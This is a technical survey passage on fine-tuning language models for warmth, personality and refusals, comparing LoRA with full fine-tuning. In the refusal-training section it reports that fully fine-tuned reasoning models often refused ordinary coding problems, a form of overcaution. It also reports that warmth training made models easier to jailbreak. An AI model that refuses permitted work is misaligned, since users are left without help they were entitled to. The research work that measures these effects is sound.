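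| Training data | Model | Before | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Llama | 50 | 42 | 70 |
| Chat logs | Qwen | 31 | 65 | 68 |
| Chat logs | DeepSeek | 68 | 57 | 72 |
| Task-aligned | Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Task-aligned | Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| Task-aligned | DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The adaptive version scored higher than the warm version all six times. With only 125 prompts, the 3-point margin for Qwen is weak evidence by itself, but the margins for Llama are 28 and 15 points. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so a change of author can't explain the difference, as it could in the no-tone run. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because the adaptive data also contain firm replies to mistaken users, which may teach honesty directly.

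The lower half of the table covers the task-aligned data, a smaller set of 4,803 examples that Shi and colleagues built to resemble the tests. GPT-4o again wrote a warm and an adaptive version of every reply. Most losses were much smaller than with the chat logs. Warm training lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 1 point and left its TruthfulQA score unchanged. DeepSeek's scores on GSM8K and TriviaQA did not fall.

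Not all of this should be credited to a better match between training and use. The set included 900 problems from GSM8K's training questions and 500 from MedQA's, so the models had trained on questions like those in the tests. It also had less than a third as many examples as the chat logs, and it taught less warmth, at least as measured by CounselBench. Llama's empathy score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on the chat logs, and Qwen's fell by 0.39. CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions, so it may have missed some of the change, but a run that barely changes a model's tone can't show that the tone does little harm to other skills. Without a neutral version of this set for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss comes from tone.

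Skills outside the set had less protection. The set contained no coding examples, and Llama's HumanEval score fell by 11 points after adaptive training. But the score rose by 7 points after warm training, and HumanEval is a small test, so chance may account for some of both changes.

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B for empathy with reinforcement learning, using another model's ratings as the reward. Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its GSM8K score stayed at 87%, but its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. As in the warmth study, math skill held steady while factual accuracy fell. This was a single run without a control, so it is only weak support for this pattern.

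In the warmth study, warm models refused the plainly harmful requests in the AdvBench test about as often as the originals. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into harmful answers. They suspect the cause is how the training data are built, and propose using examples in which a disagreeable user receives a warm reply that calms the situation without giving in. To protect accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on responses that disagree warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist might.

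### Personality training with preference pairs

Both groups taught warmth mainly by SFT. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, used DPO and LoRA at rank 32 to train a different trait, based on the contrast between Thinking and Feeling in the Myers-Briggs personality test. Thinking stands for logic and consistency, and Feeling for personal values and concern for others. Their data had 12,159 pairs of responses, each pair answering one prompt in both styles. They marked the Thinking response as preferred to train a Thinking model, and swapped the labels to train a Feeling model.

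This is a very clean opposite-tone control, because both models see the same prompts and the same responses. It also allows a simple calculation. If a model scores s₀ before training, and the two versions score s₁ and s₂ afterwards, then

shared change = (s₁ + s₂) / 2 − s₀

trait effect = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

The change shared by both runs estimates how much the training itself harms other skills, as long as the two traits have equal and opposite effects. If they don't, the shared change also includes part of the traits' effect, and only a neutral run can separate that from the effect of training.

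Liu and colleagues trained a Thinking version and a Feeling version of two Llama and two Qwen models. They tested each version on GSM8K, grade-school science questions (ARC-Easy) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). Of the 24 changes in accuracy, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points. The largest was a 2.25-point fall on BoolQ for the Thinking version of Llama-3.2-3B. The Feeling version of the same model gained 1.65 points on BoolQ, so the shared change, calculated as the average of the two, was −0.3 points.

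The GSM8K results can't show whether the models lost skill, because something in the prompt or the scoring must have failed on most problems. The two Qwen models start at 11.5% and 15.5%, which is implausibly low. For the larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues measured 87%, and Morris and colleagues measured between 76% and 88%.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the scoring was instead too lenient, because an answer counted as correct if any number in the response matched the reference. Both trained versions scored about 78% under this rule, against 79% before training. In another evaluation, which apparently counted only the final number, the Thinking version scored 35% and the Feeling version 13%. Without a score for the starting model under that second rule, it isn't clear how much was lost, but the 22-point gap means that at least one version's score must differ from the starting model's.

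The remaining changes are small compared with the noise. On BoolQ, the same Thinking version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.25% in one evaluation and 68.85% in the other, a larger difference than any of the 24 reported changes. Outside GSM8K, 14 of 16 changes were below 1.2 points. This is fair evidence that this training didn't damage simple science knowledge or reading, but we can infer little from it about harder tasks.

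Liu and colleagues found much larger effects on tasks that call for judgment. In Circa, a model has to decide whether an indirect reply means yes, no or something else, for example when someone answers an invitation with "I have an early start tomorrow". These are the accuracies for the two Llama models:

| Model | Before | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 70.5% | 23.6% |
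| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% | 41.8% | 13.1% |

The Feeling version of Llama-3.2-3B labeled 72% of the replies as unclear, up from 24% before training. Here the shared change is −11.5 points and the trait effect is 23.5 points in either direction. In the two Qwen models, accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

Training also changed how well the model followed instructions. A different task required Llama-3.1-8B to answer with a single label. It did so on 580 of 1,009 questions before training, on 819 after Thinking training, and on only 77 after Feeling training. A developer who relied on the 24 benchmark results would have missed that the Feeling-trained model added an explanation nearly every time, which could be a problem if other software needs a one-word answer.

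As with warmth, standard benchmark scores stayed nearly level while the trait changed answers that depend on judgment. The strength of the trait also matters, because small losses in a model whose personality barely changed aren't evidence that personality training is safe. On a 46-item questionnaire, the Thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B chose the Feeling answer on only two fewer items than before, and the Thinking version of Qwen2.5-7B on three fewer.

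*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained 11 personas into each of three open-weight models using synthetic data. Some of the data came from Constitutional AI, in which a model generates training data by following written principles, and the rest came from dialogues in which the model reflects on its own character. The paper found the resulting characters more robust than those produced by prompting or activation steering. Because all the weights are public, a developer can run the same capability tests on 11 personas that share a starting model. If all 11 lose a skill, the training is probably the cause, while a loss in only a few probably comes from those personas.

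### Designing the control runs

Developers can avoid most of these problems by planning the controls before generating any data. The procedure below is for SFT on rewritten replies.

1. Choose one set of prompts for every run, and have one model write all the replies. For the neutral version, give it the same instructions without the lines about tone. Unedited original replies are useful as an extra run, but they can't replace the neutral one.

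2. Compare the data sets before training on them. Average length, layout and the number of apologies should be similar unless they are part of the tone. Check a random sample for changed facts too. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 warm rewrites with the originals, but even if all 50 are faultless, up to about 6% of the whole set could contain an error. (When a sample of n has no errors, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes 300 replies.)

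3. Use the same learning rate, number of updates and order of examples in every run. If one version is unstable at the chosen learning rate, lower the rate for all of them.

4. Train each version at least three times with different random seeds, which set the random starting values of the LoRA weights. The spread between these runs shows how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. It comes on top of the sampling error of the test questions.

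5. Measure the behavior before looking at the losses. The target model should show the tone clearly, and the neutral model should sound like the starting model. If the neutral model has drifted toward another tone, as happened with Qwen in the no-tone run, it isn't a neutral control.

6. Give every model the same tests with the same prompt, including free-text questions in which the user is upset or mistaken. Check the starting model's scores against published ones. A baseline far below them, like 15% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, means that the test needs repair.

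7. Split the total change into two parts:

   cost of training = neutral score − starting score

   cost of tone = target score − neutral score

The TriviaQA scores from Shi and colleagues give a rough example, if we treat their no-tone run as neutral. Llama fell from 66% to 64% with no-tone training and to 60% with warm training, so training itself lowered the score by 2 points and warmth lowered it by another 4. DeepSeek fell from 49% to 35% with no-tone training but only to 44% with warm training, so training itself lowered the score by 14 points and warmth raised it by 9. A developer with Llama's result should work on what the warm examples teach, for instance by adding warm replies that correct the user. A developer with DeepSeek's result should leave the tone alone and look at the training settings, or mix in general data.

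If the data are preference pairs, swapping the labels and training again gives a control for the opposite tone or persona. Choosing the preferred response in each pair at random gives a rough neutral control, because the data then contain no consistent preference. The model may learn very little from such data, so this run probably underestimates how much training itself harms other skills.

If a developer can run only one control, the neutral rewrite is the best choice. An opposite tone can itself raise or lower accuracy, and if it does, the difference between the two runs no longer equals the accuracy lost to the tone the developer wants to ship.

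## Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning

If a control run shows that training lowers a model's scores regardless of tone, a developer can try changing which weights the training updates. Many people expect LoRA to do less damage than full fine-tuning, largely because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA "learns less and forgets less". Later experiments support only part of this. Nearly all of them used models trained on code, math, medicine or text classification, so applying their results to a tone or a persona takes some guesswork.

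### The original comparison

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 by training the Llama-2-7B base model on code and math. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, which matters because LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's.

They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for math. For forgetting, they took the mean of three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a described event, WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. These are the mean scores after 16 passes through the instruction data, where a higher score means less forgetting:

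| Method | After code | After math |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.559 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.517 | 0.567 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.509 | 0.568 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.609 | 0.596 |

The most lightly trained models scored around 0.65, and random guessing would give about 0.33. On code, full fine-tuning lost roughly three quarters of the model's margin over guessing, while LoRA at rank 64 lost a little under half. On math, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256 were nearly tied.

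Training a model to adopt a tone should take far fewer than sixteen passes. On code, though, the gap had already appeared after one pass, with full fine-tuning down to 0.595 and all three LoRA models still at about 0.65.

### Forgetting at the same level of learning

LoRA may have forgotten less only because it learned less, which can't be ruled out from these scores alone. A developer who needs the behavior at a certain strength has to know whether LoRA still forgets less when both methods have learned the same amount.

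A learning-forgetting curve can answer this. It plots how well each checkpoint does on the target task against how much general capability remains, so that we can compare the two methods at equal learning. These are some of the closest pairs from Biderman and colleagues, along with one case where LoRA never caught up:

| Training data | Method | Target test | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | Full, 8 passes | 0.497 | 0.446 |
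| Code instructions | LoRA rank 256, 4 passes | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Math instructions | Full, 2 passes | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Math instructions | LoRA rank 256, 4 passes | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Raw code | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Raw code | LoRA rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Raw math text | Full, 20 billion tokens | 0.293 | 0.618 |
| Raw math text | LoRA rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |

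LoRA was clearly better for training on code instructions. The LoRA model wrote code as well as the fully fine-tuned model and kept 18 more points of general capability. For training on raw code, LoRA was slightly better, but it needed five times as much text to reach that result.

LoRA had no such advantage in math. With math instructions, full fine-tuning scored 1.6 points higher than LoRA on GSM8K for the same general score, but the test has 1,319 questions, so the difference could be chance. With raw math text, full fine-tuning learned far more than LoRA and forgot a similar amount.

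The learning rates may explain part of this difference. Biderman and colleagues chose each rate by how well the model learned the target task. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for code and 10⁻⁵ for math, and the higher rate could have caused some of the forgetting in the code runs. Two other rates reached at least 90% of the best HumanEval score, so a model trained on code at a lower rate might have learned almost as much and forgotten less.

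*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments reproduced the "learns less and forgets less" pattern when each method used only the learning rate at which it learned best. When the comparison included lower rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less than LoRA. The published curves are for GPT-2, a small and old model. Both methods also used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining, which the paper reports reduces forgetting by itself. The result may not hold for an 8-billion-parameter assistant, but it suggests that the early comparison put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

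### A mixture of chat data

Biderman and colleagues came closest to behavioral training with Tülu-v2-mix, a set of about 326,000 examples that includes conversations, math, science and code. They rated chat quality with MT-Bench, 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10:

| Method | MT-Bench, 2 passes | GSM8K, 2 passes | General score, 2 passes | General score, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
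| Full fine-tuning | 5.83 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.79 | 0.296 | 0.653 | 0.629 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.60 | 0.285 | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.68 | 0.251 | 0.650 | 0.657 |

After two passes over the training data, full fine-tuning scored best on every measure. It forgot more than LoRA only after further training, which did not improve its chat performance. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of its best rate for code.

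The four MT-Bench scores are too close to rank the methods, so LoRA at rank 16 was enough to learn the conversational manner. It did less well at math, which the data also taught. These results suggest that either method can work for a friendly support assistant, which only has to learn the manner, if the training is short and gentle. But the experiment started from a base model, so it doesn't show how much instruction-following ability an existing assistant would lose.

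### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked inside the weight matrices for a difference between the two methods. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs it along a direction u. The terms with the largest σ have the most influence on what the matrix does.

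Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions of the original matrix. Most were original directions, slightly rotated. They called a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original direction was below a chosen threshold. A direction can be unlike all 4,096 original ones, even though together they span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

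In the Llama-2-7B models from the code and math experiments, LoRA introduced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning introduced almost none, as did LoRA at rank 2048 on math. Low-rank training seems to add a few strong new directions to the weights, whereas full fine-tuning makes small adjustments to existing ones.

To find out whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix:

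W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the change from training. Setting λ = 1 leaves the trained weights unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 model trained on math, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the math test by 0.1%. In RoBERTa, a small, older model trained here to recognize duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by a third with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking an ordinary direction of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders themselves contribute to forgetting, and that the new skill doesn't depend on their full strength.

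Intruders don't explain why LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning, though. Fully fine-tuned models have almost no intruders and still forgot more in most of these comparisons, so they must forget in some other way. Counting intruders needs no test questions and can help a developer choose between two LoRA runs that learned the behavior equally well, but it can't show whether a LoRA model is safer than a fully fine-tuned one.

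The same experiments add some support for LoRA when both methods learn the task equally well. RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks reached the same accuracy with both methods, but the LoRA models lost less of their ability to model ordinary text. The advantage disappeared at high learning rates, where LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

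LoRA's advantage in retaining earlier skills also disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the low ranks lost the most.

### When LoRA has little to forget

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a similar experiment. Pandey trained BERT, another small text-classification model, on four tasks in a row with five random seeds. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with rank-8 LoRA, but LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

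In this experiment, forgetting means the drop from a task's accuracy just after the model was trained on it. The model can only forget the first three of the four tasks, so we can work out how well it had learned them all:

average accuracy when freshly trained = final accuracy + ¾ × forgetting

This gives about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A model that always gave the most common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. LoRA appears to have forgotten so little because it had barely learned the tasks, probably because Pandey trained both methods at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is normal for full fine-tuning of BERT but low for LoRA.

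Pandey attributes LoRA's lower forgetting to its frozen weights. Forgetting fell sharply once he froze more than about 95% of the model, and training only the final classifier worked about as well as LoRA. These results fit his explanation, but they could also occur if the mostly frozen models had learned less, so the experiment is weak evidence that LoRA protects existing skills while teaching new ones.

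### When LoRA learned less and forgot more

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a case where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it with each method on 10 million tokens of math text until its loss on unseen math text began to rise. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting educational web text.

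All methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which probably explains why LoRA learned less. Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines both found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA is also more sensitive to the choice of rate. In the Llama-2-7B sweeps, LoRA performed less than 90% as well at any other rate as at the best one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model trained to detect unsafe prompts. At four times its best rate, LoRA lost 3.4 points of accuracy, while full fine-tuning lost 0.2.

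The shared learning rate doesn't explain the extra forgetting so easily, because a rate that is too low should change the model less and leave more of its old skills intact. A slow LoRA run might have drifted further by taking many more steps before the stopping rule ended it. However, in other runs, with full fine-tuning of a tiny model, Marek and colleagues found that below a certain learning rate the extra steps didn't change how much the model had forgotten by the time it reached a given loss. If LoRA behaves the same way, the cause must be something else. It could be the model's small size or a poor choice of rank or α, which the paper leaves to its published code.

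The experiment shows that LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence of how a well-tuned LoRA run would do. To find out, someone would have to repeat it with several learning rates for each method and a few LoRA ranks, then compare models that had learned the same amount of math.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) is another counterexample. It compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models trained on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered the average score on five general tests by 1.9 points with a smaller training set and 4.7 with a larger one. LoRA lowered it by 6.0 points, and the models also learned the guidelines less well than with full fine-tuning.

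### What the rank changes

To find when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data at ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate search for the learning rate in each case. High-rank LoRA followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed it at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. The researchers measured only how well the models learned, not how training affected their other skills.

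They explain the pattern by capacity. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, so by this rule it can hold about 6 million bits. The warmth training set of Ibrahim and colleagues had fewer than 4 million tokens, so even a rank-1 adapter could in principle have memorized all of it, and learning a tone should require much less capacity.

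This rule is only approximate. It suggests that rank 16 on Llama-2-7B, with about 40 million parameters, should have just enough capacity for the 73 million tokens of code instructions, but after four passes it scored 0.358 on HumanEval, compared with 0.498 at rank 256. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) confirms the general pattern for memorized facts, with higher ranks holding more and every rank eventually filling up. Learning a friendly tone for a support assistant probably uses far less than the available capacity, but learning a product catalog might not.

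In short runs, rank may hardly matter. LoRA multiplies the product BA, which is a sum of r rank-1 terms, by α/r. With α fixed, this averages the terms, so the expected change at the start of training is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines found that early learning curves were nearly identical across ranks.

LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, which keeps the first step about the same size across ranks only if α stays fixed. Biderman and colleagues set α to 2r, so the factor is 2 at every rank and the update's r terms add up instead of averaging out. At the same learning rate, the first step at rank 256 is then expected to be 16 times as large as at rank 16. Their higher-rank models may have forgotten more partly because they were trained with larger steps, although the researchers halved the learning rate for rank 256 on code to keep training stable.

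Shuttleworth and colleagues found that a fixed α of 8 led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than α = 2r, at equal performance on the target task. Thinking Machines uses a fixed α of 32, which equals 2r at rank 16, so the disagreement between the two mostly disappears at that rank.

Measurements of forgetting at different ranks don't all agree, either:

- Thede and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks after legal training.
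- In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), ranks 16, 32 and 64 all scored about 41.4 on tests outside the training domain, and only rank 128 fell, to 38.9. These models had trained on 7 million question-and-answer examples.
- Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and report that rank was the dominant influence on forgetting. Even so, 500 steps at rank 16 produced five times as much forgetting on MMLU as their best run with other examples mixed in.

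A low rank therefore doesn't guarantee safety. A high rank may also differ less from a low one than it appears to. In one run in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), a rank-128 adapter had an effective rank of only about 67, meaning it spread its change over roughly half the available directions.

Some behaviors seem to need more than a small adapter. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank up to 128 when models had to learn multi-step procedures, for example in travel and insurance. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the best possible rank-128 approximation of the weight change from full fine-tuning would have captured only 42.5% of its squared size.

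That figure doesn't prove that the task needs a high rank. Biderman and colleagues point out that, for their own high-rank updates, a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. LoRA's score on the travel task also fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank rose. If capacity were the only problem, a higher rank should have helped, so the training settings were probably part of the problem too. Still, a LoRA adapter may teach a company's assistant a friendly tone but fail to teach it a ten-step refund procedure.

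### Choosing for a tone, persona or refusal pattern

LoRA is a sensible first choice for these behaviors, mainly for practical reasons. It needs much less memory than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines calculates that it also takes about two thirds of the computation per pass, although Biderman and colleagues found it somewhat slower in standard software. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can remove the adapter if something goes wrong. One server can hold several adapters at once, so the developer can test a target model against its controls without a separate server for each. LoRA may also protect other skills better, but the developer has to check for this.

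Rank 16 with α = 32 is a reasonable starting point. It matched full fine-tuning in chat quality on Tülu-v2-mix, and by the capacity rule it has more than enough capacity for a few thousand replies. A developer could then try ranks 4 and 64 to see whether either preserves more of the model's other skills at the same strength of tone. Very low ranks may also work, since researchers have trained refusals into a reasoning model with a rank-1 adapter.

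The adapter should cover all seven matrices in each layer, or at least the three feedforward ones. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines later found that attention-only adapters learn less well. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a feedforward-only adapter with 240 million, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. These tests measured only learning, so an attention-only adapter might still forget less.

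Small batches are also safer for LoRA. Thinking Machines found that in some settings LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and that a higher rank didn't reduce the gap. The gap was smaller at 32 examples per batch.

Full fine-tuning is worth trying when LoRA can't make the behavior strong enough, or when the behavior includes long procedures or many new facts. Its learning rate should be tuned separately, starting from about a tenth of LoRA's. With a low learning rate and two passes through the data, full fine-tuning did no more damage to other skills than LoRA on the chat mixture.

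Comparing only the final checkpoints can make the wrong method look better. Suppose a LoRA model ends training with 80% of its replies rated friendly and a 2-point loss in math, while a fully fine-tuned model ends with 95% and a 4-point loss. If an earlier checkpoint of the fully fine-tuned model also reached 80% and had lost only 1 point, full fine-tuning was the better method for that level of friendliness, even though the final checkpoints make LoRA look safer. The developer trained the fully fine-tuned model for too long. Developers can catch this by saving a checkpoint every 50 steps or so and testing each one for both friendliness and math.

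A company that later wants to add a second behavior, such as a refusal pattern, should avoid merging the first adapter into the model and training another on top, because intruder dimensions accumulated in RoBERTa when it was trained this way. It could instead train one new adapter on both sets of examples, starting from the original model. If the two behaviors belong to different products, Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping the adapters separate.

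## Training refusals into a reasoning model

Refusing harmful requests is one of the few behaviors on which researchers have compared LoRA and full fine-tuning directly. Much of this work uses reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, so developers add refusal training afterwards. If they use full fine-tuning for this, the model can lose its reasoning gains.

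### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen assistant. They used full fine-tuning and made five passes through 1,000 examples from one of two data sets:

- DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with refusals. The thinking before each refusal is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!"
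- SafeChain also pairs harmful requests with refusals, but the model first reasons about the request at length.

The table shows results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, in percent. AIME has 30 competition math problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 has 500 math problems. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
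|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below that of the original assistant. SafeChain training lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. On the other two models, DirectRefusal training lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. One of them, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer.

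Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

This definition doesn't distinguish a model that reasons worse from one that refuses to do math. If a model refuses a share q of the problems, then

score = (1 − q) × accuracy on the problems it attempts

If s1.1-32B had kept its 91.6% accuracy on the MATH-500 problems it attempted, refusing 47% of the problems would have been enough to lower its score to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues don't report how many problems the model refused, so we can't tell from their scores how much skill it lost.

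Some of the lost performance probably comes from refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) note that their fully fine-tuned models would often refuse ordinary coding problems. The usual test software hides these refusals by starting each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushes the model to write code. That sentence also makes a reasoning model skip its thinking, so the researchers removed it.

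### Refusals in the model's own words

The training examples may also cause damage because another model wrote them. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this with the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They asked the model to rephrase each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original text wherever the rewrite was too long or included comments on the task.

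Full fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the average score on four reasoning and knowledge tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Full fine-tuning on the rewritten data lowered it only to 48.7%. The share of replies to harmful requests that were safe rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original data and to 96.3% with the rewritten data.

Rewriting takes little effort and is clearly worth trying, but it may not work for the reason that Xie and colleagues give. It may instead help because it replaces one fixed sentence of thinking with varied reasoning, which gives the model less practice at cutting its thinking short. STAR-1, a data set that already contains careful reasoning, gained only 3.4 points from rewriting, while R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows a fixed three-step structure, gained 21.2. Training on the original reasoning, reworded in varied ways by another model, would help separate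 the two explanations.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) takes a similar approach. It steers a model toward refusing so that the model generates its own safety reasoning, then trains the model on that reasoning.

### Why a small update might be enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes too many directions in the weights. They measured this with the stable rank, which uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the weight change, ordered from largest to smallest:

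stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A weight change with ten equally strong directions has a stable rank of 10. If one direction has strength 10 and the other nine have strength 1, the stable rank is 1.09, because almost all of the change lies along one direction. In a 14-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal, the stable rank of the change was roughly 40 to 100 in most layers.

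Refusal seems to need far fewer directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier studies in which one or a few directions in a model's activations controlled whether it refused. They therefore expected a low-rank update to teach refusals while disturbing less of the model's reasoning. A high stable rank gave them a reason to try LoRA, though it doesn't prove that all those directions did harm.

### What rank-1 training preserved

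They trained two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. All three had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had learned to reason from its outputs. They made five passes through DirectRefusal with full fine-tuning and ten with rank-1 LoRA on the feedforward matrices. After every pass, they tested a checkpoint on AIME, GPQA and two sets of coding problems, averaging over eight answers per question.

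The paper defines the safety score as the share of replies judged harmful, but this must be a mistake. The paper describes the untrained models as having low safety and treats the upper right of each plot as the best result, so a higher score means a safer model.

LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to those of the starting models. The 14B model lost a little on coding and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model sometimes improved. LoRA training made twice as many passes over the data, so longer training can't explain the damage from full fine-tuning.

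The comparison still favors LoRA because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA. Testing every checkpoint shows how shorter runs would have done, but not how runs at a lower rate would have done. Full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁶ might have preserved much more of the model's reasoning ability.

With LoRA, a learning rate that is too low can keep the model from learning to refuse. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal at a rate of 10⁻⁵ with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in 4-bit form to save memory. The model kept its reasoning ability, but its scores on three safety tests were identical to the starting model's, so it had apparently learned no refusals. With the rewritten data and the same settings, 98.7% of the model's replies to harmful requests were safe, and its reasoning score didn't fall.

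Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest update that still worked in the 14B model:

- Rank 1 gave the best tradeoff between safety and reasoning on AIME, and was close to the best on GPQA.
- Adding LoRA to the attention matrices brought no clear benefit over the feedforward matrices alone.
- The up projection was enough by itself. It is one of two feedforward matrices that widen the input before the down projection narrows it again. Training only the up projection did better on coding than training all three feedforward matrices, while the down projection alone did clearly worse.
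- Layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 did as well as all layers on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on coding. Early or late layers did worse.

Developers can use these results as a starting point for training refusals, but the results come from one model and may not hold for other models or behaviors. Tone, for example, may depend on different layers.

### A linear model of surplus rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyzed a much simpler case to explain when LoRA should preserve an old skill. Their model is a single matrix W that has learned an old task and is then trained on a new one. Each task has a correct matrix Θ and its own input directions, plus weak noise in all other directions. The loss on a task is

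L = s² × (squared error of W relative to Θ, in the task's directions) + σ² × (squared size of W in all other directions)

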